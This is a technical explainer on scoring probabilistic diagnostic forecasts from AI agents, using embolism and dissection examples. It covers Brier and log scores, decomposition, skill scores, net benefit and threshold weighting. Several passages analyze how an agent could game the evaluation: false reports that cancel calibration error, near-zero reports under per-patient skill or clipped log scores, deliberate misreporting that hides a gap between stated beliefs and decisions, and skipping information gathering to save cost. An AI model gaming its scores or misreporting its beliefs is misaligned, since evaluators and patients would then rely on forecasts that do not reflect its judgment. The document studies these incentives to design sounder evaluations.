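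Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for coming close to the true answer. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's argument that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. They call this debatable, since meteorologists have wanted scores that reward near misses. Anyone who accepts Bernardo's argument should use the log score when there are more than two possible answers, because it is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability of the true one.

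The choice between the Brier score and the log score can also depend on the decisions the forecast will inform. A doctor might order a scan whenever the probability of embolism exceeds some threshold, which depends on how much worse a missed embolism is than an unnecessary scan. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish that expresses a proper score for yes/no forecasts as a weighted total of the losses from such decisions, over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.02 counts about 13 times as much as one of 0.50. A hospital that scans at low probabilities therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, though publishing both takes little extra work.

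### Splitting the average into three parts

An average score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published what became the standard way of splitting the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose an agent gives yes/no forecasts of embolism for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have one, and uses only three probabilities.

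| Forecast | Patients | With embolism | Observed frequency | Adds to calibration term | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.0030 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.0040 | 0.0090 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.0070 | 0.0105 |

The calibration term compares each forecast with the observed frequency in its row. In the last row the gap is 0.20 and the row holds a tenth of the patients, so it adds 0.20² × 0.1 = 0.0040. Resolution compares the observed frequency in each row with the overall base rate of 0.10. In the last row that gap is 0.30, which adds 0.30² × 0.1 = 0.0090. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the agent can't change it, and here it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900. The Brier score is calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0070 − 0.0105 + 0.0900 = 0.0865. Averaging the 1,000 squared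 errors directly gives the same figure.

Good forecasts have a low calibration term and high resolution. Real agents use many more than three probabilities, so evaluators usually group similar forecasts, and the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms by comparing three sets of forecasts. If the agent had reported the observed frequencies in the table (0.05, 0.10 and 0.40), its Brier score would have been 0.0795. The calibration term, 0.0070, is how much better this is than the agent's actual score. The resolution, 0.0105, is how much better it is than the 0.0900 the agent would have got by giving every patient the base rate.

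The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix calibration but can't improve resolution. A hospital that has seen the table can treat the agent's 0.60 as 0.40, provided that the next thousand patients resemble the last thousand. This kind of adjustment doesn't help if the agent gives the same probability to patients with and without an embolism.

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on Savage's paper, reprints the passage in English. On a yes/no question, an expert who gave a probability of zero to every patient with an embolism and one to everyone else would have the worst possible Brier score. But a doctor who knew about this habit could reverse every forecast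 and never miss an embolism. The expert's resolution is perfect, and all of the loss comes from calibration.

The log score splits the same way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score has a calibration part and a resolution part, and that a better-informed forecaster does better on resolution.

### Why calibration error isn't enough

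Research on AI systems often reports only calibration error, usually as an average gap like the 0.275 in *Aletheia*. The agent in the table has a calibration error of 0.05, because one row has 300 patients and a gap of 0.10, and another has 100 patients and a gap of 0.20.

An agent could get a calibration error of zero by giving all 1,000 patients a probability of 0.10. It would look better than the agent in the table, although its forecasts would not help anyone decide whom to scan. Brier made this point in 1950 about a table of 85 rain forecasts. The forecasts were poorly calibrated, since it rained only about half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. But he added that good calibration would not have been enough to show that the forecasts were useful, because the most useful forecasts are usually those near 0 or 1.

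Calibration error can also reward a false report over an honest one. The agent in the table gave 0.20 to 300 patients, but only 30 of them (10%) had an embolism. Suppose it now sees 150 patients and correctly believes that each has a 40% chance of embolism. If it reports 0.40, the earlier error remains. If it reports 0.20, half the risk it believes they have, about 60 of them will have an embolism, and the 0.20 row will then hold about 90 embolisms among 450 patients. That rate matches the reported 20%, so the false reports remove the calibration error in that row.

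A strictly proper score doesn't reward this. Each of those 150 false reports adds (0.20 − 0.40)² = 0.04 to the expected Brier loss, whatever the agent reported before. A calibration table is reasonable to publish alongside a proper score because it shows which probabilities need correcting, but it shouldn't be used to decide which agent is better.

### Comparing an easy clinic with a hard one

Suppose 1% of breathless patients at a general practice have an embolism, compared with 20% at an emergency department. Forecasting the local base rate for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.0099 at the practice and 0.1600 at the emergency department. An agent that scores 0.0105 at the practice is therefore slightly worse than a constant forecast, while one that scores 0.1200 at the emergency department is much better than a constant forecast, even though its score is more than eleven times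 worse than the first agent's.

A skill score makes this comparison explicit. For a loss whose best value is zero, it is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss / base-rate forecaster's average loss)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, or 100%, the base-rate forecaster has 0, and any forecaster worse than the base rate has negative skill. The agent at the practice has a skill of −6%, and the one at the emergency department has 25%. The agent in the table of 1,000 patients has 3.9%, which would rise to 11.7% if the hospital corrected the agent's calibration.

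The base rate should come from earlier patients, because nobody knows the frequency among the current ones in advance. In an example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had known that frequency in advance and said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts have a skill of 55% against that baseline. A forecaster who used a past frequency of 0.2 would have scored 0.44, which gives a skill of 57%.

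Skill scores remove the effect of the base rate, but some clinics remain harder than others. For example, two clinics might each have a 10% rate of embolism. At the first, half the patients have a 1% risk and half have a 19% risk, and the chart shows which patients are in which group. An agent that gets every risk right will average a Brier score of 0.0819, which is a skill score of 9%. At the second, every patient has a 10% risk and nothing in the chart separates them, so the best possible agent has a skill score of zero. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases. The safest way to compare two agents is therefore to run both on the same patients.

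Skill scores also generally aren't proper, even when the underlying score is, because they divide the agent's loss by the base-rate forecaster's loss. Suppose an evaluator computes skill on a single patient, the base rate of embolism is 0.10, and the agent also believes the probability is 0.10. If the agent reports 0.10, its skill is zero whatever happens. But the base-rate forecaster's loss is 0.01 if the patient has no embolism and 0.81 if the patient has one, so the agent's loss counts 81 times as much in the first case. The agent therefore maximizes its expected skill, at 88%, by reporting about 0.0014.

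Murphy showed that the benefit of this trick becomes negligible for the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows. So it is fine to publish one skill score for a year's patients, but a bad idea to reward an agent for its skill score on each patient. Subtracting the agent's loss from the base-rate forecaster's loss avoids the problem. The agent can't influence the base-rate forecaster's loss, so it still does best in expectation by reporting its honest probabilities.

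### History

Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters had been trying his score on six-hour rain forecasts. He reported some initial criticism, which he attributed partly to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence. Savage later called Brier's paper the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules.

The log score came soon afterwards. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to a lecture I. J. Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, in which he proposed a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. The lecture was printed in 1952 and again in 1992 as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992). Gneiting and Raftery also say that the word "proper" apparently came from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy had already worked out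 in 1956 what all proper rules for a finite list of outcomes have in common.

Savage developed the theory further in a paper published in December 1971. He argued in the last section that experts, including doctors, should state their opinions as probabilities, and he hoped that regular practice with proper scores would help people pin down what they believed. He also noted that paying experts large amounts based on their scores makes them think harder but distorts their answers, because a person may care more about avoiding a big loss than about winning the same amount. He thought small or purely symbolic payments might work better.

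Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, states that proper scoring rules assume the forecaster is risk neutral and cares only about the average score. He considers this often unrealistic for people. The assumption can also fail for software. A developer who wants first place among fifty agents on a leaderboard may do better with exaggerated probabilities, which make both very good and very bad scores more likely.

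Murphy published his decomposition and his work on skill scores in 1973. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper extended the theory from lists of outcomes to almost any quantity a forecaster might predict.

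## What a good score shows about the reasoning behind it

We score differentials because nobody can see whether the agent weighed the conditions on them. But a score only measures how well the agent's probabilities matched the confirmed diagnoses. Drawing conclusions about the agent's reasoning from that score requires the following argument.

1. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent does best by reporting what it believes.
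2. An agent with better-informed beliefs can expect a lower loss.
3. Weighing the alternative diagnoses makes an agent's beliefs better informed.
4. So the score rewards an agent for weighing the alternatives, even though nobody watches it do so.

This is mostly right as an account of incentives. But a good score doesn't show that the agent weighed the alternatives, because an agent can get good information in other ways.

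### Whether a stated probability is a belief

A proper scoring rule gives an agent a reason to report its probabilities honestly only if the agent is trying to get a low loss. If nobody has trained or instructed a language model to do that, the score measures whatever probabilities the model produces.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability of disease in four diagnosis tasks, then asked again after telling them their answers would be scored by squared error. Answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Those from Llama-4 Scout, a smaller model, changed substantially more. The experiment can't show whether the stronger models were already reporting honestly or ignored the scoring rule.

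A model also may not have a single belief to report, because its forecast depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write in that run. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

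### What information is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 breathless patients have a pulmonary embolism. One agent gives every patient the base rate of 0.10 and gets a yes/no Brier score of 0.090. Another agent uses something in the charts to separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. It gives 0.30 to 200 patients, of whom 60 have an embolism, and 0.05 to the other 800, of whom 40 do.

| Forecast | Patients | With embolism | Average Brier loss |
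|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 0.2100 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 0.0475 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0800 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguishes between patients, so its lower loss comes entirely from resolution. Its log score is also better, at 0.281 against 0.325.

Under any proper rule, information can't raise the expected loss of an agent that reports honestly. If the second agent ignored what it had noticed and reported 0.10 for everyone, its average loss would be 0.25 on the 200 patients and 0.05 on the 800, or 0.090 overall, the same as the first agent's. Because the rule is proper, reporting its honest probability for each group would do at least as well in expectation.

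The same point follows from the arch formed by an honest forecaster's expected loss. Call its height H(p). The arch traces the lowest of the straight lines for fixed reports, so it can never bend upwards, which makes H concave. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) proves this for every proper rule. Now suppose a finding splits patients with an average risk of p into a share w with risk p₁ and a share 1 − w with risk p₂. A straight line between two points on a concave curve never rises above the curve, so

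w H(p₁) + (1 − w) H(p₂) ≤ H(p)

In the example, 0.2 × 0.2100 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080, which is below H(0.10) = 0.090. Under a strictly proper rule, the loss always falls if the two risks differ.

For the Brier score, the expected gain equals the average squared change in the forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forecasting, derives this from a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Here the expected gain is 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010.

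Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that, under strictly proper rules, more information lowers the expected loss unless it reveals nothing new about the outcome. Their theorem covers ideal forecasts, meaning those whose probabilities are right given the information behind them. An agent that overreacts to information can do worse than one that didn't notice it. For example, if the second agent had picked out the same 200 patients but given them a probability of 0.60, its Brier score would have been 0.098.

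### Whether weighing alternatives adds information

Unlike a test result, weighing alternative diagnoses adds no new information to the chart. An ideal forecaster would already know everything the chart implies, so thinking longer couldn't help it. Real agents miss some of those implications, so comparing diagnoses can help them much as new information would.

Suspicion of an embolism can come from two findings together, such as low oxygen and a clear chest X-ray. Low oxygen alone might suggest pneumonia, and a clear X-ray alone is reassuring. Together they are a reason to suspect an embolism, because a pneumonia bad enough to lower the oxygen would usually show on the X-ray. An agent that checks how well each diagnosis explains both findings is likely to notice this, whereas one that takes the findings separately may not. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives an extreme case, in which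 the outcome is determined by whether two random bits match, so either bit is useless without the other.

Careful weighing of the evidence sometimes leaves a forecast unchanged. A doctor may think hard about embolism in a patient with a strained muscle and end up at the 2% she started with. That is good practice, but weighing the evidence improves a proper score only if it changes the forecast, and only if the changes are in the right direction on average.

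### Good scores from agents that weigh nothing

Suppose the triage nurse had written "possible PE" in the notes of those 200 patients. An agent that assigns PE a probability of 0.30 whenever it finds those words, and 0.05 otherwise, will score 0.080 by relying on the nurse's judgment rather than weighing the evidence itself.

Evaluators can check for this by scoring, on the same patients, a simple forecaster that reads only the triage note. If it also gets 0.080, the agent has not improved on the note. They can also delete the nurse's remark and run the agent again. Both checks depend on someone thinking of the triage note as a possible source, and a chart contains many other signs of what clinicians suspected, such as the tests they have already ordered.

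Pattern-matching is harder to detect. A model trained on many records may go straight from "breathless, recent surgery, fast pulse" to a 0.30 probability of embolism without comparing it with other diagnoses. Experienced doctors recognize some illnesses this way too. The probability gets the same score as it would if it had been reached by careful comparison, and it is as useful to the patient, at least while new patients resemble those in the records.

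*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a set of 750 cases for testing agents that audit patient records, shows that a correct final answer doesn't establish that the agent carried out a defensible investigation. The benchmark therefore also grades the evidence the agent cites and the steps it takes. Probabilities are harder to get right than a single answer, but a good score on them doesn't establish that the reasoning was defensible either.

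### How many patients it takes

If an agent estimates a patient's chance of having an embolism at 2% and the patient has one, a reviewer can't tell from that case alone whether the agent judged the risk well or never considered it.

The same is true of comparisons between agents. In the 1,000-patient example, the better-informed agent gets the worse score on 180 patients, namely the 140 with a forecast of 0.30 who have no embolism and the 40 with a forecast of 0.05 who do. On a random sample of 100 such patients, it would have the worse overall score about one time in eight. An evaluator would need nearly 600 patients for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. A morbidity and mortality conference reviews individual patients, so it can learn something about the agent's record from a score but very little about the case being discussed.

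### Paying for the extra check

Information can improve an agent's forecasts and still not be worth getting. Suppose the agent needs a patient's old records to produce the 0.30 and 0.05 forecasts. If its reward is 1 minus its Brier loss, fetching the records adds an average of 0.010 points per patient. If the developer deducts 0.02 points for the time and computing each fetch takes, an agent that maximizes its reward will forecast 0.10 for everyone without checking the records. Those forecasts will still be honest and perfectly calibrated.

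Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, worked out which proper rule gives the strongest incentive to gather information when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Without that limit, an evaluator could strengthen the incentive just by multiplying every reward by a hundred. Under the best rule for a yes/no question, the only thing about the forecast that affects the reward is whether it is above or below the base rate. One version for a base rate of 0.10 is as follows.

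| Forecast | Reward if embolism | Reward if no embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 or below | 0 | 1/9 |

An agent with only the base rate has an expected score of 0.10 points whichever row it chooses. With the old records, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95/9 = 0.144 points. The gain of 0.044 exceeds the 0.02 charge and is more than four times the gain under the Brier score. This ratio is larger when the evidence is weaker. If the records moved the forecasts only half as far from 0.10, the gain under this rule would halve, but the Brier gain would fall to a quarter of its size.

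The rule's drawback is that it gives forecasts of 0.11 and 0.90 the same reward, so it is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule formally fixes this, but leaves the agent only a tiny incentive to get the exact number right. The evaluator must also know the base rate to use the rule. For evaluators who don't, Li and colleagues prove that the Brier score's worst-case incentive is within a factor of 32 of the best available, which is a loose guarantee. It seems sensible to keep the Brier or log score for judging forecasts, and to consider the two-row rule only when an agent isn't bothering to look.

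Li and colleagues model a forecaster who either makes the effort or doesn't. They describe work by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) on a forecaster who can buy one sample after another, like flips of a biased coin. Neyman and colleagues identify the best scoring rules as the price of a sample approaches zero. An agent that can keep requesting cheap blood tests is closer to this second forecaster.

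A differential with many conditions weakens the incentive further. If evaluators average ten yes/no Brier scores, the gain from checking for embolism alone drops from 0.010 to 0.001. Li and colleagues, who were thinking of peer-graded homework, suggest letting the forecaster choose which item to be scored on after studying all of them. This would be risky in a hospital, where an agent might check the easiest condition and ask to be scored on that. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) allow for separate effort on each task. They find that one of two simple rules always comes within a constant factor of the best. The first adds up the separate scores within fixed limits, and the second gives full marks only for reports that pass a threshold.

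### Listing a condition, judging it and acting on it

Suppose a record contains "pulmonary embolism, 0.05" and the agent didn't order a scan. A reader could conclude that the agent listed embolism, that it had good grounds for the 0.05, or that the 0.05 is why it didn't order the scan. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

The record alone is enough to show that the agent listed the condition. A score can support the claim that the agent's probabilities were well founded if it covers many patients and is better than the agent could have got by forecasting the base rate or copying any obvious source. Even then, it supports this claim about the agent's embolism forecasts in general, not about the 0.05 given to this patient.

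A good score is not evidence that an agent acted on its probabilities. Two agents with identical forecasts get the same score, even if one scans every patient with a probability above 0.10 and the other scans everyone over 60 and works out the probabilities afterwards for the record.

Decision2Care shows that a system can forecast diseases without using those forecasts to choose tests. Bao and colleagues' software queries the model separately for the probability that a given test is needed, and orders the test if that probability reaches 0.5. The differential comes from another query, which the software records "without changing the course of the work-up". In the patient without a gallbladder, the 0.45 for embolism after the abdominal scan therefore played no direct part in the choice of the chest scan. The same model produced the embolism forecast and the probability that the chest scan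 was needed from the same findings, so the two numbers probably reflect similar judgments.

### Testing whether the forecast guides the action

Yamin and colleagues propose two tests that need only an agent's stated probabilities, its decisions and the true diagnoses. The first is whether the agent's decision contains information about the patient that the stated probability doesn't. Suppose an agent gives 100 patients a 0.20 probability of embolism and 20 of them have one, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. It scans 50 of the patients and sends 50 home. If 16 of the scanned patients have an embolism and 4 of those sent home do, the agent's decisions contain information that its forecasts don't. The second test is whether the agent's choices shift consistently towards treating the patient as ill when its stated probability rises.

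They ran both tests on GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Each model judged 200 cases in each of four tasks, which covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test showed that the decisions held information about the true diagnosis beyond the stated probability. The gains were mostly modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others, and in four combinations it didn't help at all. The decisions clearly rose and fell with the probabilities in nine combinations and went in the opposite direction in one.

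Some of that extra information may come from the method. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. But if a model's belief changes from run to run, as Smolin and Wilder found, the decision may rest on a different belief from the one the model reported. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by letting the model reason once, copying the conversation, then asking one copy for a probability and another for a decision.

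The researchers also found that beliefs and decisions were closely linked in capable models. They asked each model 16 questions about each case, including whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and estimated one underlying belief from the answers. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief estimated from all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent and often required a higher probability when the researchers described the same choice as a bet.

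A model that passes all these tests may still not be using its forecast to make its decision. Yamin and colleagues say that their tests wouldn't expose a sufficiently sophisticated agent that misreports on purpose. A more ordinary possibility is that the model derives its forecast and its decision separately from the chart, and the two are compatible.

An evaluator can get more direct evidence by removing one finding from the chart, such as a swollen calf, and running the agent again, as Bao and colleagues did with Decision2Care's diagnoses and treatment choices. If the embolism forecast falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and the agent stops ordering the scan, the forecast and the action have changed together. If the forecast falls but the agent still orders the scan, something else probably led it to order the scan. If neither changes, the agent may have ignored the swollen calf, or the rest of the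 chart may have contained the same information.

Even when both the forecast and the decision to order the scan change, the swollen calf could be affecting them separately. To rule that out, the evaluator has to change the forecast without changing the chart. If the agent reads its own forecast before acting, the evaluator can replace 0.30 with 0.03 and see whether the agent still orders the scan. Developers can also make the forecast determine the action by having software order the scan whenever the forecast passes a fixed threshold, but then anything the agent knows and didn't include in the forecast can't affect the decision.

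## Rare and dangerous diagnoses

Aortic dissection had the smallest probability in the chest-pain forecast, 0.02, but is the most dangerous of the diagnoses to miss. An average score gives it very little weight. A wrong probability adds the square of its error to the expected Brier loss, and a forecast for a 2% risk can be too low by at most 0.02, so even a forecast of zero would add only 0.0004.

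Suppose evaluators use squared error to score a separate yes/no forecast for each condition, and the true risks are 0.45 for musculoskeletal pain and 0.02 for dissection. Reporting half the true risk adds 0.0506 to an agent's expected loss for musculoskeletal pain but only 0.0001 for dissection, about 500 times less. If agent A reports 0.02 for dissection and agent B reports 0.001, nearly ruling it out, B's expected loss is higher by (0.02 − 0.001)² = 0.000361 per patient. A would lose that advantage by reporting 0.47 instead of 0.45 for musculoskeletal pain, which adds 0.0004 to its expected loss.

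Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that the Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally whether the forecast is too high or too low. For a 2% risk, a forecast of zero therefore ties with 4% and beats anything higher. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows more generally that, for any risk below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above twice the true risk. For the same 2% risk, the log score, which depends on ratios, gives an agent a penalty of 0.041 for reporting 0.1% and only 0.012 for reporting 5%, whereas the Brier score penalizes the 5% forecast more.

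*The problem with the Brier score* calls this preference for zero a mistake and concludes that nobody should use the score to evaluate forecasts. That conclusion goes too far, because which error is worse depends on how the doctor uses the forecast. A forecast of zero would lead a doctor who scans at 1% to wrongly skip the scan, while a forecast of 5% would lead a doctor who scans only above 4% to scan when they shouldn't.

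### How many patients it takes to tell A from B

On any one patient, the difference between the two agents' losses can take only two values.

| B's loss minus A's | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a dissection | 0.037601 | 2.9957 |
| Patient without one | −0.000399 | −0.0192 |
| Average (2% and 98% of patients) | 0.000361 | 0.0411 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00532 | 0.422 |

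The standard deviation is the gap between the first two rows multiplied by √(0.02 × 0.98), which is 0.14. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / average)²

This gives about 1,700 patients with confirmed diagnoses for the Brier score, of whom about 34 would have a dissection, and about 830 for the log score, of whom about 17 would.

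Agent B gets the better score on the 98% of patients without a dissection, so the overall comparison depends on how many dissections turn up. Under the Brier score, A scores better overall if more than 1.05% of patients have dissections, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Under the log score, the threshold is only 0.64%. The true rate of 2% is further from that threshold, so chance is less likely to hide A's advantage under the log score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general reason. When one of the two forecasts is right, a test based on the log score closely resembles the likelihood ratio test, the most powerful test available.

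Evaluators need proportionally more patients for rarer diseases. If the true risk were 0.2% and B forecast 0.01%, they would need about 17,400 patients with the Brier score and 8,400 with the log score.

### What the log score costs

The average log score becomes infinite if even one confirmed diagnosis was given a probability of zero. Developers usually prevent this by clipping, which means setting a minimum for the probability or a maximum for the loss. How they set that limit matters for rare diseases.

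*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that a log score is no longer proper if it treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. An agent that believes the risk of dissection is 0.0005 has an expected loss of 0.00395 if it reports that belief, but only 0.00345 if it reports zero. Reporting zero avoids a small loss on every patient without a dissection, and the floor limits the loss on a patient who has one to 6.9. The agent does best by reporting zero whenever its belief is below about 0.0027, which is higher than the floor itself.

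It is safer to move the report itself into the range from 0.001 to 0.999 and score both outcomes on the adjusted number. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that the best allowed report is then the one closest to the agent's belief. The agent therefore has no reason to misreport a risk of 0.002, but risks of one in 2,000 and one in a million are both scored as 0.001.

The limit should therefore be well below any probability that matters clinically. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses one in a million, which caps the loss at 13.8. One such miss among 1,000 patients still adds 0.0138 to the average, a third of the expected difference between A and B. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) instead leaves the score unchanged and mixes a little of a uniform forecast into the agent's own. In the chest-pain case, spreading 0.5% of the probability equally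 over the five answers would give each a probability of at least 0.001.

### When the better Brier score does more harm

A treatment threshold is the probability at which the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. For a suspected dissection, acting means ordering a CT scan of the aorta. If a doctor considers a missed dissection 99 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

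Net benefit measures how well an agent's forecasts serve a doctor with threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × t/(1 − t)

Here a true positive is a scanned patient with a dissection, and a false positive is a scanned patient without one. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight given to an unnecessary scan relative to a missed dissection, so at a threshold t of 1%, 99 unnecessary scans count as much as one missed dissection.

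Suppose 10,000 patients have chest pain. Of these, 2,000 have an 8% risk of dissection and 8,000 have a 0.5% risk, for a total of 200 dissections. Agent C recognizes the high-risk group but overestimates its risk, and agent D treats everyone as low-risk.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the 2,000 high-risk patients | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Forecast for the 8,000 low-risk patients | 0.005 | 0.005 |
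| Brier score | 0.0216 | 0.0198 |
| Log score | 0.092 | 0.111 |
| Patients scanned at a 1% threshold | 2,000 | 0 |
| Dissections missed | 40 | 200 |
| Net benefit | 0.0141 | 0 |

Agent D has the better Brier score because its error in the high-risk group is 0.075, smaller than C's 0.12. But a doctor who follows D misses every dissection. If each miss counts as 99 unnecessary scans, D's total harm is equivalent to 19,800 unnecessary scans and C's to 5,800.

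The agent with the best log score is the right choice here, but it wouldn't be at every threshold. If the doctor scanned only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, following C would lead to 2,000 scans of patients whose true risk, 8%, is too low to justify them. C's net benefit would fall to −0.0044, worse than scanning nobody.

### The Assel critique and the replies

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) made this objection in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, using hypothetical tests for a condition that 20% of patients have. Their example was cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, where missing the spread is much worse than operating unnecessarily. The first test detects 95% of patients with the condition and correctly clears 50% of those without it. The second detects 50% and clears 95%. When the results are scored as forecasts of zero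 or one, the second test has a much better Brier score than the first (0.14 against 0.41). But at a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is lower than the first test's (0.0979 against 0.1689) and lower than that of operating on everyone (0.1579).

They found the same problem with miscalibrated models. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.1708 against 0.1540) but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. They recommend net benefit for deciding whether to use a test or model in the clinic, though they have used Brier scores in early model development. Assel and Vickers (2025) make a similar case against another popular measure in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, and still recommend net benefit.

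The main reply uses Schervish's result that the Brier score weights the losses from decisions equally at every threshold. To see this for dissection, count an unnecessary scan as t and a missed dissection as 1 − t, which keeps their ratio right for a doctor with threshold t. If the agent reports q for a patient without a dissection, doctors with thresholds below q will scan unnecessarily. Adding up their losses gives

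∫₀^q t dt = q²/2

If the patient has a dissection, doctors with thresholds above q miss it, and their losses total (1 − q)²/2. Both results are half the Brier score, as *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) also shows.

Only 4.5% of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds between 0.5% and 5%. Half of it falls on thresholds above 50%, which would suit a doctor who scans only when a dissection is more likely than not. This weighting also explains the result for the two lymph-node tests. The sensitive test has the higher net benefit below a threshold of 20% and the specific test does above it, so an average over all thresholds favours the specific test. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows, however, that at any single threshold, net benefit and the corresponding slice of the Brier score favour the same model.

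Net benefit is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. At a 1% threshold, it gives the same result for forecasts of 2% and 90%, so it can't show whether the agent reported the probabilities it believes.

### Weighting the thresholds

The replies to Assel and colleagues suggest averaging only over thresholds that doctors might use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* by moving any forecast outside the chosen range to the nearest end of it, computing the Brier score, and then subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the forecasts. For thresholds from 0.5% to 5%, agent C's forecast of 0.20 becomes 0.05 and D's forecasts stay the same. Before the subtraction, C scores 0.0189 and D scores 0.0198, so C now has the better score.

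They tested the restricted Brier score on models of breast cancer risk, where recommended thresholds for the preventive drug tamoxifen range from 1.66% to 3%. A model they had tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four models, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When the score was restricted to the recommended range, the same model had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. They also reran the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, and the restricted Brier score ranked the tests in much the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold.

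Restricting the range makes the score proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts above 5% count the same. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by giving some weight to every threshold. Each threshold's loss is lowest on average when the doctor acts on the true risk, so any weighted total is proper. It is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. An evaluator could weight thresholds between 0.5% and 5% twenty times as heavily as the rest, and C would still beat D. Zhu and colleagues instead use smooth weight curves, one of which peaks at a threshold of 1/8, for patients in whom a miss is about seven times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

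Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, treat the relative harm of errors as known and the frequency of the disease as uncertain. Their adjusted log score averages net benefit over a plausible range of frequencies, which suits a developer who doesn't yet know which hospitals will use the agent. The score spreads weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 has about half its weight on each side of one in 1,000.

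Weighting scores by the consequences of errors can change which agent wins, but it doesn't increase the number of dissections in the sample. Comparing agents A and B only at a 1% threshold would still take about 1,540 patients. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted scores were generally no more powerful than those based on ordinary scores. In response, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that weighting can help when a forecaster does well in the region of interest and badly elsewhere.

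### Multiplying the loss when the patient has a dissection

A hospital might prefer something simpler, such as multiplying the loss by 50 whenever the patient turns out to have a dissection. This makes the score improper. With a multiplier k, an agent that believes the risk is p and reports q expects a Brier loss of

kp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope with respect to q is −2kp(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which is zero when

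q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

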